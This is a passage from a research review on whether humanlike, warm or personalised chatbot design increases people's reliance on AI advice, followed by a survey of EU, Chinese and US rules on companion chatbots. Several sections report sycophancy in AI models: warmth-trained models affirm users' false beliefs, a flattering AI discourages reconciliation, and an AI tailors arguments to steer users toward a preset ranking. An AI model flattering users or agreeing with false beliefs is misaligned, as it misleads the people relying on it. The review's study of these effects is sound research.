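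The plain versions were also somewhat warm. In the flood experiment, participants rated the neutral assistants 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.4 for the warm ones. Current chatbots already write fluently and politely, so extra praise may add little to an effect that all versions share. Designers can therefore learn from these experiments what happens if they add emojis to a modern chatbot, but not what would happen if they removed everything humanlike from it.

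### Matching the user's personality or circumstances

Besides being friendly in general, a chatbot can adapt its manner to a particular user. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) compared this with adapting the argument. They had 240 people rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and then rank them again. The AI matched its style to some participants' personalities, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts. For others, it linked its arguments to their values and circumstances, such as job, age and income. Some participants got both adaptations and some got neither.

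Matching the participant's personality did not reliably change decisions, but when the AI tailored its arguments, the share of participants who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, and the rankings moved closer to the AI's. The AI used the same facts about the companies in every version.

This result doesn't fit either of the main explanations of reliance very well. Tailored arguments changed people's decisions without detectably changing how intelligent, likeable or trustworthy they thought the AI was. People noticed the tailoring and said the AI had influenced them more. The simplest explanation is that an argument about saving for a family persuades a parent whatever the parent thinks of the AI, although with 120 people in each group compared, a small change in perceived intelligence could have gone undetected.

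In the flood experiment, tailoring instead made the neutral assistant less persuasive. The personal references were only analogies, and a hobby has no bearing on a flood budget, whereas income and age affect how much risk an investor should take. Users may therefore have good reasons to listen to tailored financial advice, although the AI in the financial experiment used their circumstances to support a ranking that was not based on them.

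Rahman and colleagues cite two other studies in which an AI's manner affected impressions and decisions differently. In one, matching a system's style to the user's personality improved people's opinion of the system but didn't make it more persuasive. A dominant style persuaded people more but made them like the system less. In the other study, an AI's personality affected how trustworthy and competent people thought it was, but not how much they gave to charity.

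Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants decided how much to donate after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants judged the chatbot to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but also more sycophantic. The chatbot offered more facts and justified its recommendations more often. But donations did not differ between the groups, including the group that received no advice. Since neither kind of advisor changed what people gave, the experiment can't show which qualities make advice effective. People may treat a donation as a question about their own values, where even a very competent advisor has little authority.

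## Personal advice, long-term use and vulnerable users

Most of the experiments described so far asked adults factual questions in a single session, so humanlike presentation probably had little chance to affect reliance. A factual question has a right answer, so it makes sense to judge an advisor by what it knows. Someone deciding whether to forgive a friend may care as much about whether the advisor means well, and may never learn whether the advice was right. Attachment also takes time to form, and a lonely person may respond more strongly to a friendly manner than the average participant.

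### Investment advice from a partner or from "Alex"

*The Trusted Partner for financial decision making*, by Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky, compares an AI advisor with a romantic partner, the person whose goodwill most people doubt least. Dolan (2026) describes its four experiments in *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted*. The participants, who were all in relationships, imagined inheriting $10,000 and chose between a riskier and a safer investment fund. They then read a recommendation to switch to the other fund and rated how likely they were to follow it.

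The 301 participants in the first experiment were more willing to follow advice from their partner than from an AI. The second experiment, with 298 people, added an AI advisor called "Alex". Participants were about as willing to follow Alex's advice as their partner's. They were less willing to follow advice from the same kind of AI without a name. Affective trust, the feeling that the advisor cared about them, predicted their answers better than cognitive trust in its ability did.

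A first name doesn't indicate investment skill, so an effect of the name would be strong evidence for humanlike presentation. The evidence is limited, however, because only one of the four experiments tested the name, and the finding that Alex matched a partner rests on the absence of a significant difference. With about 100 people per group, a difference had to reach nearly 0.3 standard deviations to be significant. Reani and colleagues, with about four times as many participants, found that a first name made a financial advisor seem almost no more human.

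The affective trust result may show more about why people listen to their partners than about why they listen to AI. A partner usually cares about the participant and may be affected by the outcome of the investment, and this difference between partners and machines presumably accounts for much of the variation in affective trust. In the flood experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where the only advisor was an AI, emotional trust did not significantly predict decisions.

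Hermann told Dolan that people might act differently if the consequences were real. Participants risked no money and reported an intention instead of making a final choice.

The last two experiments, with 445 and 376 people, tested advice from a partner who had used AI to prepare it. Participants were as willing to follow this partner as one who had worked without AI. An AI's recommendation may therefore gain influence when a trusted person passes it on, whatever the AI looks or sounds like.

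### Whether people act on the advice

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, although the researchers had told them to treat it with caution.

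This figure isn't comparable with the 58% switch rate in the country quiz because nobody recorded what participants would have done without the chatbot. Someone who already planned to see a doctor and got the same advice from GPT-4o would count as having followed it. Even in the control group, 59.5% reported following advice. Participants may also have remembered following suggestions that they had only considered.

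Still, participants reported following advice on serious matters too. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. The share was also above 60% for suggestions that a language model graded as high-stakes because they were consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

Luettgau and colleagues varied how cautious and how practical the chatbot's advice was, and whether it had access to participants' personal details, but not how humanlike it was. Only access to personal details reliably made a difference, raising reported advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%. Tailored arguments had a similar effect in the investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues.

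Participants who had received advice on personal problems reported no better well-being at the follow-up than those who had talked about hobbies.

### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment on repeated chatbot use. The 992 participants talked with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day about relationship topics such as setting boundaries and repairing a strained friendship. After each conversation, they rated the chatbot and said how willing they were to act on its suggestions.

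That willingness rose by about 0.08 points per session. Perceived competence rose by 0.14 points and closeness to the chatbot by 0.15. Because these two perceptions rose together, the experiment can't show whether people became more receptive because the chatbot seemed capable or because it felt like a friend. The topics also changed from day to day, and some may have suited the chatbot better than others.

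Akbulut and colleagues randomised whether a chatbot remembered earlier conversations, which could make it seem more like a friend. One version received a summary of the previous sessions, another received a profile based on a survey, and a third had no information about the participant. Neither form of personalisation made people feel closer to the chatbot or think it more competent.

After the first session, participants were less willing to act on advice from the two personalised versions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they have built any rapport. This can't be the whole explanation, because the version with memory had nothing in memory yet on the first day. A better explanation, given in a footnote, is that both personalised versions had different instructions from the start.

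On the last day, participants suggested unusual uses for a household item with the AI's help, believing that part of their bonus depended on the suggestions being plausible. Some of the AI's ideas were impossible, and participants who had used a personalised chatbot all week accepted no more of these than the others did. Those whose chatbot had a memory may have accepted slightly more of the plausible ideas (p = 0.027, not corrected for multiple tests). Five days with a chatbot with a memory did not make people noticeably less critical of its ideas in this task.

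By the end of the experiment, participants were also more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. In two of the three groups, they had become less comfortable asking people. This is a different kind of reliance from switching to an advisor's answer, but it could make overreliance worse, since a friend who hears about a problem might notice that the AI's advice is bad.

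On moral questions, people seem to pay attention to the AI's reasons. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Landes and others that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People rarely adopted advice that was badly justified.

### Warmer and colder chatbots over four weeks

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of the effects of a humanlike manner over time. Its main trial assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how strongly their replies encouraged a relationship with the user. The warmest versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have lived experiences and showed an interest in the user. The coldest were formal and did none of this. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday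 for four weeks.

Instructions can lose their effect during a long conversation, so the researchers changed the model's internal activity directly:

steered activity = normal activity + λ × relationship-seeking vector

The vector is a direction in the model's internal activity associated with relationship-seeking behaviour. λ has five settings from −1 to +1. At 0 the model behaves normally, while positive values make it seek a relationship and negative values make it avoid one.

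The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, averaged over the month:

| Rating | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |

The warm versions made people feel much more understood but only slightly more reliant. The reliance score covers more than following the AI's advice. It also includes using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, so even the 2.7-point difference may partly reflect a wish for company. The steered models may also have given different advice as well as sounding different.

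The subject of conversation made a larger difference. Participants assigned to emotional and personal topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those assigned to debates about British policy, and the gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. This fits the idea that personal conversations give an AI more influence. But the topic could explain much of the gap, because a chat about a family argument gives people more to act on than a chat about tax policy.

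Experiments that add praise or emojis to an already friendly chatbot don't compare it with a cold one, and the trial helps with this weakness. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 corresponds to a λ of about 0.28, on the warm side of neutral, so their coldest versions were much colder than anything most people use. Even compared with these, the warm versions increased stated reliance only a little.

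Liking and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth settings, and the appeal of the warm versions faded with use. In the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Yet people became more attached to the warm AI over the same period. Sadness at the end of conversations grew, most steeply for the warm versions.

### Emotional dependence and deference

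Attachment to an AI is different from deference to its advice. Someone can miss a chatbot during an outage but ignore its advice about money, or accept its answer to every medical question without caring if another company's chatbot replaced it. In the country quiz, frequent users of companion apps such as Replika switched to ChatGPT's answers less often than other participants did. This is evidence against the idea that emotional involvement with AI generally makes people defer to it.

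*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI that concerns dependence only. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers found no significant effect of the voice or the type of conversation on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use.

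People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. People who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it were also more emotionally dependent, though the trial did not randomly assign these feelings either.

The result is evidence against the claim that an expressive voice makes people emotionally dependent within a month, although the study could have missed small effects. It doesn't show that the voice has no effect on people's decisions, because the study didn't measure whether anyone took ChatGPT's advice.

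Dependence could still lead to more deference indirectly. A person who talks to an AI every evening will bring it more decisions, and may stop asking anyone else. De Visser and colleagues found that people lose trust more slowly after errors when an advisor is humanlike, which would add to the problem. No trial described here has followed people long enough, with advice of known accuracy, to test this.

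### Lonely, older and young users

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness appeared to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may then have made them lonelier.

A large experiment supports the second half of that cycle. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations reduced life satisfaction and increased both loneliness and depressed mood. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the experiment had more than 12,000 participants, far more than the MIT and OpenAI trial.

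The two trials are compatible because they tested different things. MIT and OpenAI varied the form of the conversations and detected no effect, while Fréget and colleagues varied whether people had personal conversations with AI at all. If both are right, a chatbot's voice matters less to loneliness than how often people confide in it. A plainer voice would then do little to protect lonely users unless it also made them talk to the AI less.

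Making a chatbot more supportive may not do much to ease loneliness. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, from the University of British Columbia, describes an experiment in which students chatted on Discord with "Sam", a bot designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Chatting with Sam did not reduce students' loneliness, but texting with another first-year student did.

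These studies measured how users felt, so they can't show whether lonely people follow bad advice more readily. Lonely people plausibly do, because they have fewer people to check it with. But they might want company from the AI and have no interest in its opinions.

There is less evidence on older users. Goodman's experiment included older adults, but every assistant had a voice, so it can't show whether a voice affects older people more than younger ones. Older people may also be less likely to use AI for companionship. Kirk and colleagues found that the odds of having used AI for companionship or emotional support fell by about 2% for each year of age, which would make a 65-year-old's odds less than half of a 25-year-old's.

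Children could be more susceptible to a humanlike design because they have had less practice judging who knows what they are talking about. They also commonly use AI for companionship; Kirk and colleagues cite a report that as many as 70% of American teenagers do. But the trials of personal advice recruited adults, and their results may not carry over to children, who may have had less time to learn that a friendly program can be wrong.

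### Training a model to be warm

The experiments on presentation varied how advice was presented but kept its content the same. In a real product, content and presentation may change together. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether training a model to sound friendlier also makes its answers worse.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping their meaning and factual content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: two versions of Llama, one each of Mistral and Qwen, and GPT-4o itself. They gave the original and warm models the same questions on medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

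Every warm model made more mistakes. On average, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The paper's abstract reports larger increases, of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and the hardest conditions.

The gap depended on what the user said along with the question:

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
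|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the AI | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models did worst with users who were upset or mistaken. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

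Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten to be cold and direct. The cold models performed about as well as the originals or better. The warm models, except for the smallest, also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The warm models gave shorter replies, but this explained little of the increase in errors. These results make it likely that warmth caused the extra errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

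The size of the effect in current products is uncertain. All five models date from 2024, and companies may use training that rewards both warmth and accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues think training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, might avoid the problem.

If the loss of accuracy from warmth training persists, a warmer model could increase overreliance even when users are no more inclined to follow its advice. In a hypothetical example, users adopt 60% of a chatbot's answers, regardless of its manner or whether the answers are right. If 20% of the answers are wrong, users adopt 12 wrong answers for every 100 the chatbot gives. If warmth training raises the share of wrong answers to 27%, they adopt about 16.

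However, the harm here comes from the training. Adding a voice, a face or a first name to an otherwise unchanged model would not affect its error rate.

### Flattery

Agreeing with a mistaken user is one form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested how sycophancy affects people's judgment of their own conflicts. Participants who talked to a flattering AI became less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a non-flattering one. The flattering model's replies were less likely to mention the other person or address that person's point of view, which may be part of the reason.

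Participants nevertheless trusted the flattering AI more, rated its answers as better and said they were more likely to use it again. The higher quality ratings suggest that flattery can make an AI seem more competent, perhaps because an advisor that agrees with someone may look perceptive. If so, believing an AI is capable and being charmed by it are not always separate causes of reliance. This could help explain why flattery was associated with more switching in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

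The switch rate is a poor measure of flattery's influence, because a flattering advisor seldom disagrees with the user. Suppose a man is sure that his sister owes him an apology, and an AI tells him he is right. He has not switched, so the judge-advisor experiment would record no reliance. But he may now be less likely to call her. To detect this influence, researchers have to record how sure people are before and after the advice, and what they then do.

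Market pressure may also favour flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers during training may reward warmth over correctness, and note that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o personality update over concerns about sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues found that people like a relationship-seeking AI less after a month than their first impressions suggest. A company that trains on immediate approval could therefore make its chatbot more ingratiating than its regular users want.

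## Rules and proposals on humanlike AI design

Governments have begun to regulate humanlike AI, but mostly for reasons other than reliance on its advice. Legislators in China and the United States worry mainly about emotional dependence, suicide and children. The European Union's main concern is deception, although the European Commission also wants people to know when they are dealing with an AI so that they don't rely on it too much.

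A law can require a company to tell users that its chatbot is an AI, which doesn't restrict the chatbot's design. It can restrict humanlike features or roles, for instance by banning virtual girlfriends for teenagers. It can also forbid manipulative conduct, such as making users feel guilty for logging off, regardless of how human the system seems. Several laws do more than one of these.

State legislators in the US introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), so the table covers only the main laws and a few of the bills:

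| Law or bill | Status | Users covered | Main requirements | Is overreliance on advice a stated aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Applies since August 2026 | Everyone | Disclosure, unless it is obvious that the system is an AI | Yes, according to the Commission |
| China's Interim Measures | In force since July 2026 | Users of companion-like services | Disclosure; no inducing dependence; no virtual partners or relatives for minors | No, but they ban manipulating users into unreasonable decisions |
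| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Users of companion chatbots | Disclosure if users might be misled; suicide safeguards; break reminders for minors | No |
| New York S3008C | In force since November 2025 | Users of companion chatbots | Reminders that it is a computer; crisis referrals | No |
| Oregon SB 1546 and Washington HB 2225 | Take effect in January 2027 | All ages, with extra rules for minors | Self-harm safeguards; for minors, limits on manipulative tactics | No |
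| New York S 9051 | Passed the legislature in June 2026 | Under-18s | No companion chatbots | No |
| GUARD Act (US Senate) | Reached the Senate calendar in May 2026 | Everyone | Disclosure that it is not human and has no professional credentials; no AI companions for minors | No |

None of these rules appears to ban a humanlike voice, a first name or the word "I".

### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

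The EU has the broadest rule, which requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is an AI. The European Commission states in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) that the rule is meant to let people make informed decisions about the system's outputs, avoid overreliance and adjust their trust accordingly. The Commission attributes this purpose to Recital 132 of the AI Act, but the risks named in that recital are impersonation and deception. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the purpose more narrowly.

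Article 14 of the Act deals with overreliance more directly. It requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the systems' output. This duty applies whether or not a system seems human.

Under Article 50, humanlike design matters mainly because providers can skip the notice when the system is obviously an AI. A realistic voice or a human profile picture makes this less obvious. The Commission wants to limit the exception to cases where an average user would have almost no doubt. It also rejects vague notices, such as the label "assistant" on its own, and notices that appear only in the terms and conditions.

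One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but the European Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, including AI companions and financial, legal and health advice. This is one of the few cases where a regulator treats advice as a reason for stricter disclosure rules.

By contrast, a diagnostic assistant that only trained health professionals can use needs no notice, because they already know it is an AI. They can still follow its wrong advice, so the exemption makes sense if the notice is meant to stop people mistaking a machine for a person, but less sense if it is meant to prevent overreliance.

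Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* compares China's disclosure rules with American ones, which are mostly narrower. California requires companion chatbot operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and New York requires reminders that the user is talking to a computer.

The GUARD Act would go further, requiring chatbots to tell users of all ages that they are not human and lack professional credentials, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI companions*. Someone who knows that a chatbot is a machine may still think it as good as a doctor, and the statement about credentials at least addresses that belief. A related California law, AB 489, has barred AI systems since January 2026 from implying that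 their health advice comes from a licensed human professional.

### Whether disclosure changes reliance

A notice can correct a mistake or remind people of something they already know, and a correction can have a large effect. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves as chatbots sold as much as proficient workers. When the chatbot disclosed its identity at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers thought the disclosed chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, so disclosure may have reduced purchases partly by lowering perceived competence.

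However, buying from a cold caller is different from taking advice one has asked for. People probably also had a lower opinion of chatbots in 2019 than they do now, so the same notice might reduce a company's sales less today.

Labels on written arguments seem to matter much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

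The advice experiments support the same conclusion. People in the country quiz often switched to answers they thought came from ChatGPT. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI advisor was more persuasive than the human ones, although nearly everyone recognised that it was an AI.

Disclosing that an advisor is a machine could even increase reliance among people who think machines are better at the task. The labelling experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues fits this idea, but it is only indirect evidence because it compared an AI label with a human label rather than with no label.

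None of these experiments tested a reminder that reappears every few hours. Such a reminder might be more useful to a user who has grown attached to an AI companion than to someone checking a fact.

### Restricting humanlike features and roles

China's Interim Measures, which took effect on July 15, 2026, are the main attempt to regulate humanlike AI as a category. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services for the public that simulate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They don't cover customer service, factual question-answering, work assistants, education or scientific research unless these also involve such interaction.

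The Measures would therefore not cover most of the advisors in the experiments on reliance. They would not apply to a chatbot with a human face and a warm voice that answers questions about populations or diagnoses symptoms, unless it also formed a continuing emotional relationship with the user.

For the services they cover, the Measures restrict the roles an AI may play more than its features. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other humanlike services. Adults may still have virtual partners, but providers must tell every user that they are interacting with an AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use.

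Companies removed more than the text seems to require. Just Security reports that China's two most popular AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, shut down the personas users had created. In March 2026, Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen about 166 million. Tencent's Yuanbao had already removed such personas. All three companies left their general-purpose assistants running.

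ByteDance redirected Doubao users to Maoxiang, a separate companion app. Maoxiang's mode for minors offers only four personas: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a tutor in classical Chinese and a homework helper. Children can therefore still have a humanlike advisor, but only in a teaching role. Since children tend to believe teachers, this restriction does little to reduce overreliance. The mode also doesn't always switch on, since Maoxiang's privacy policy describes age checks as something the app "may" require.

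China may regulate appearance more directly. Its internet regulator has put draft rules on "digital virtual humans" out for consultation, according to Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. The rules would cover virtual figures and the personalities they present, including those outside companion services.

Two American proposals would instead restrict minors' access to companion chatbots. New York's S 9051 would bar companies from offering them to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation (Tech Times, *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids*, 2026). The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors nationwide. Senator Hawley's office said the bill was meant to protect children from sexual content, encouragement to self-harm and "emotional companions" when it announced that the bill had passed committee (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to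 Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

Several other federal bills have similar aims. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act as a response to children's "reliance" on chatbots, meaning that they turn to chatbots for emotional support and companionship, not that they follow chatbots' recommendations. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that the senators' bill would prohibit romantic interactions with children. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

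### Restricting manipulative conduct

China's Measures also forbid "excessively catering to users" in ways that induce emotional dependence or damage their real relationships. This ban could cover some of the flattery that made people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict. The Measures bar providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact or control users' psychology.

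Another clause bans using emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. This is the companion rule that comes closest to addressing bad advice, but it would not obviously apply to a friendly chatbot that gives a wrong answer by mistake, since nobody has manipulated the user. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the Measures (2026), providers of humanlike services that involve health or finance must also follow the rules of the authorities in those fields, so the quality of medical or investment advice is mostly a matter for other regulators.

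Enforcement may be difficult. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), although the authorities can also order a company to stop the service. Providers must assess a service's safety before launch, but Just Security points out that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence. It is also hard to tell when comfort becomes dependence, and the rules leave much of that judgment to the companies.

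Chinese officials and state media give dependence as the main reason for the rules. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% wanted to chat only with AI. According to Just Security, the same survey found that a similar share tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves. The second finding is much closer to overreliance, but Xinhua emphasises the first.

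In the EU, Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers both plain and humanlike systems. The new laws in Oregon and Washington restrict specific tactics, such as reward loops and messages in which the chatbot acts as if the user were abandoning it, but only for minors. No dedicated statute gives American adults comparable protection. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they evaluate the safety of their companion chatbots, but nearly a year later it had not brought a case or made a rule.

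### What researchers and companies propose

Some researchers want chatbots to sound less like people. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for work on user interfaces, argued against chatbots calling themselves "I" in *On AI Anthropomorphism* (2023), a published debate with Michael Muller of IBM. Shneiderman thinks the pronoun misleads users about what a machine is and obscures the responsibility of the people who built it. His argument concerns honesty and accountability, so it would hold even if the pronoun had no effect on whether people follow advice.

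Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) that companies should build systems that present themselves only as AI and do not claim to have feelings. He mainly fears that people will come to believe AI systems are conscious and campaign for their rights. *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (Schwitzgebel and Sebo, 2025) proposes more generally that an AI should provoke emotional reactions that fit its actual capacities and moral status. Under this policy, a design can also go wrong by making people care too little about a system that deserves moral concern.

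OpenAI has tried to keep ChatGPT from seeming to have feelings of its own. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (2025), Joanne Jang, then in charge of model behaviour at the company, wrote that ChatGPT should be warm and helpful but should not try to form emotional bonds or have a fictional life story, romantic interests or a fear of death. Jang defended words such as "think" and "remember", however, because they help people without technical knowledge understand what the system is doing.

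This compromise keeps the features that users like most, but it would leave in place the friendly manner that made people slightly more likely to accept wrong answers in one of the experiments by Yazan and colleagues. A company's products also don't always follow its stated policy. For example, OpenAI released a sycophantic update in 2025 and then had to withdraw it.

A third group would vary humanlike design by setting. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recommend rules that take account of cultural differences, and Cohn and colleagues would give a model a voice only when it is likely to be right. The second idea is unusual because it ties a humanlike feature to accuracy. It would be hard to apply because a company would need to know in advance which answers are reliable, and users might find it odd if the voice kept disappearing.

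### The case for humanlike design

Critics say restrictions can take away something useful. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, makes this argument about children in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). Ambrose writes that many bills copy age checks, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media policy. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, which would let children keep using tools that help them.

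Civil liberties groups object for different reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes another federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, arguing that it would make a decision that belongs to parents (Mullin, 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*). The Record reports that privacy advocates also consider the wording of the GUARD Act too broad.

Technology firms are trying to exempt some of their most important products from the chatbot laws that states are writing, McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*. Exempting general-purpose assistants would matter a great deal for reliance on advice, because people ask these systems about medicine, money and work. An assistant can also become a companion without being designed as one, as when a student starts confiding in a study aid.

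Many users find comfort in humanlike AI, and China's shutdowns took it away from some of them with ten days' notice. Some had built personas modelled on dead relatives or partners, and others had talked to the same virtual lover every day for two years. Some parents, though, were relieved by the shutdowns. Just Security also cites research in which short chatbot conversations eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults. But in the large French trial by Fréget and colleagues, 28 days of personal conversations with AI made people lonelier, so the comfort may not last.

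Article 6 of China's Measures encourages companies to develop humanlike services for child care, companionship for older people and support for people with particular needs. Accessibility is also a reason to keep some humanlike features, since a spoken assistant may be the easiest to use for someone who is blind or cannot read well. Supporters of humanlike expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", want chatbots to use them so that people will be more careful with the answers.

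## Does overreliance justify restricting humanlike design?

Current laws on humanlike AI mostly address other problems, but some researchers want designers to make AI less humanlike so that people rely on it less. Ibrahim and colleagues, in their paper on measuring and mitigating overreliance, suggest cutting back typing indicators and word-by-word output, which make a chatbot seem to be composing a reply as a person would. An argument for making such changes compulsory needs four premises:

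1. Humanlike design makes users see an AI as more humanlike.
2. Seeing it as more humanlike makes them rely on it more.
3. This added reliance is misplaced.
4. Restricting humanlike design would reduce it at an acceptable cost.

### Premise 1: the design makes an AI seem more human

In the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, a name, an emoji, informal language and a sociable manner together made a chatbot seem more human. Single features often have much less effect. Calling a financial advisor "David" or having a question-answering system call itself "I" made almost no difference.

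One objection to restricting humanlike design is that users would treat a chatbot as a person anyway. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) treats users' questions as containing an assumption that the model is humanlike, which the model's reply can then reinforce. Someone who asks a chatbot "Was I wrong to miss my brother's wedding?" is already treating it as able to judge, and could ask the same question in a plain text box.

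Still, the reinforcement can be substantial. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used the relationship-seeking versions rated their AI about 14 points closer to "friend" on a 100-point scale from tool to friend. Everyone talked to the same underlying model, so its manner must have caused the difference. Premise 1 therefore holds better for an AI's overall manner than for its name or pronouns, and a rule against first names would miss the features that matter most.

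### Premise 2: seeming human increases reliance

Most experiments that measured decisions found no clear effect of humanlike presentation. People followed advice about equally often with or without a humanoid body on the robot, faces on the panel of advisors, a natural-sounding voice or a warm manner in the flood-budget assistant. The main exception is the fact-checking experiment, in which people agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when the chatbot was warm.

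Supporters of restriction can reply that these experiments were too small. Suppose a friendly voice raises the switch rate from 50% to 52%. An experimenter would need about 9,800 disagreements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase, even if every decision were independent. The experiment on symptoms and voices had 324 disagreements in total. If an AI disagreed with its users ten million times a day, the same increase would produce 200,000 more switches a day. If the AI were wrong in a fifth of the disagreements, 40,000 of those extra switches would be to wrong answers.

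This is a good reason not to treat the null results as proof of no effect, but it doesn't show that there is one. The same experiments can't rule out that a friendly voice *lowers* the switch rate by 2 points, in which case banning it would increase reliance. Legislators need some reason to expect that a friendly voice increases reliance rather than reducing it.

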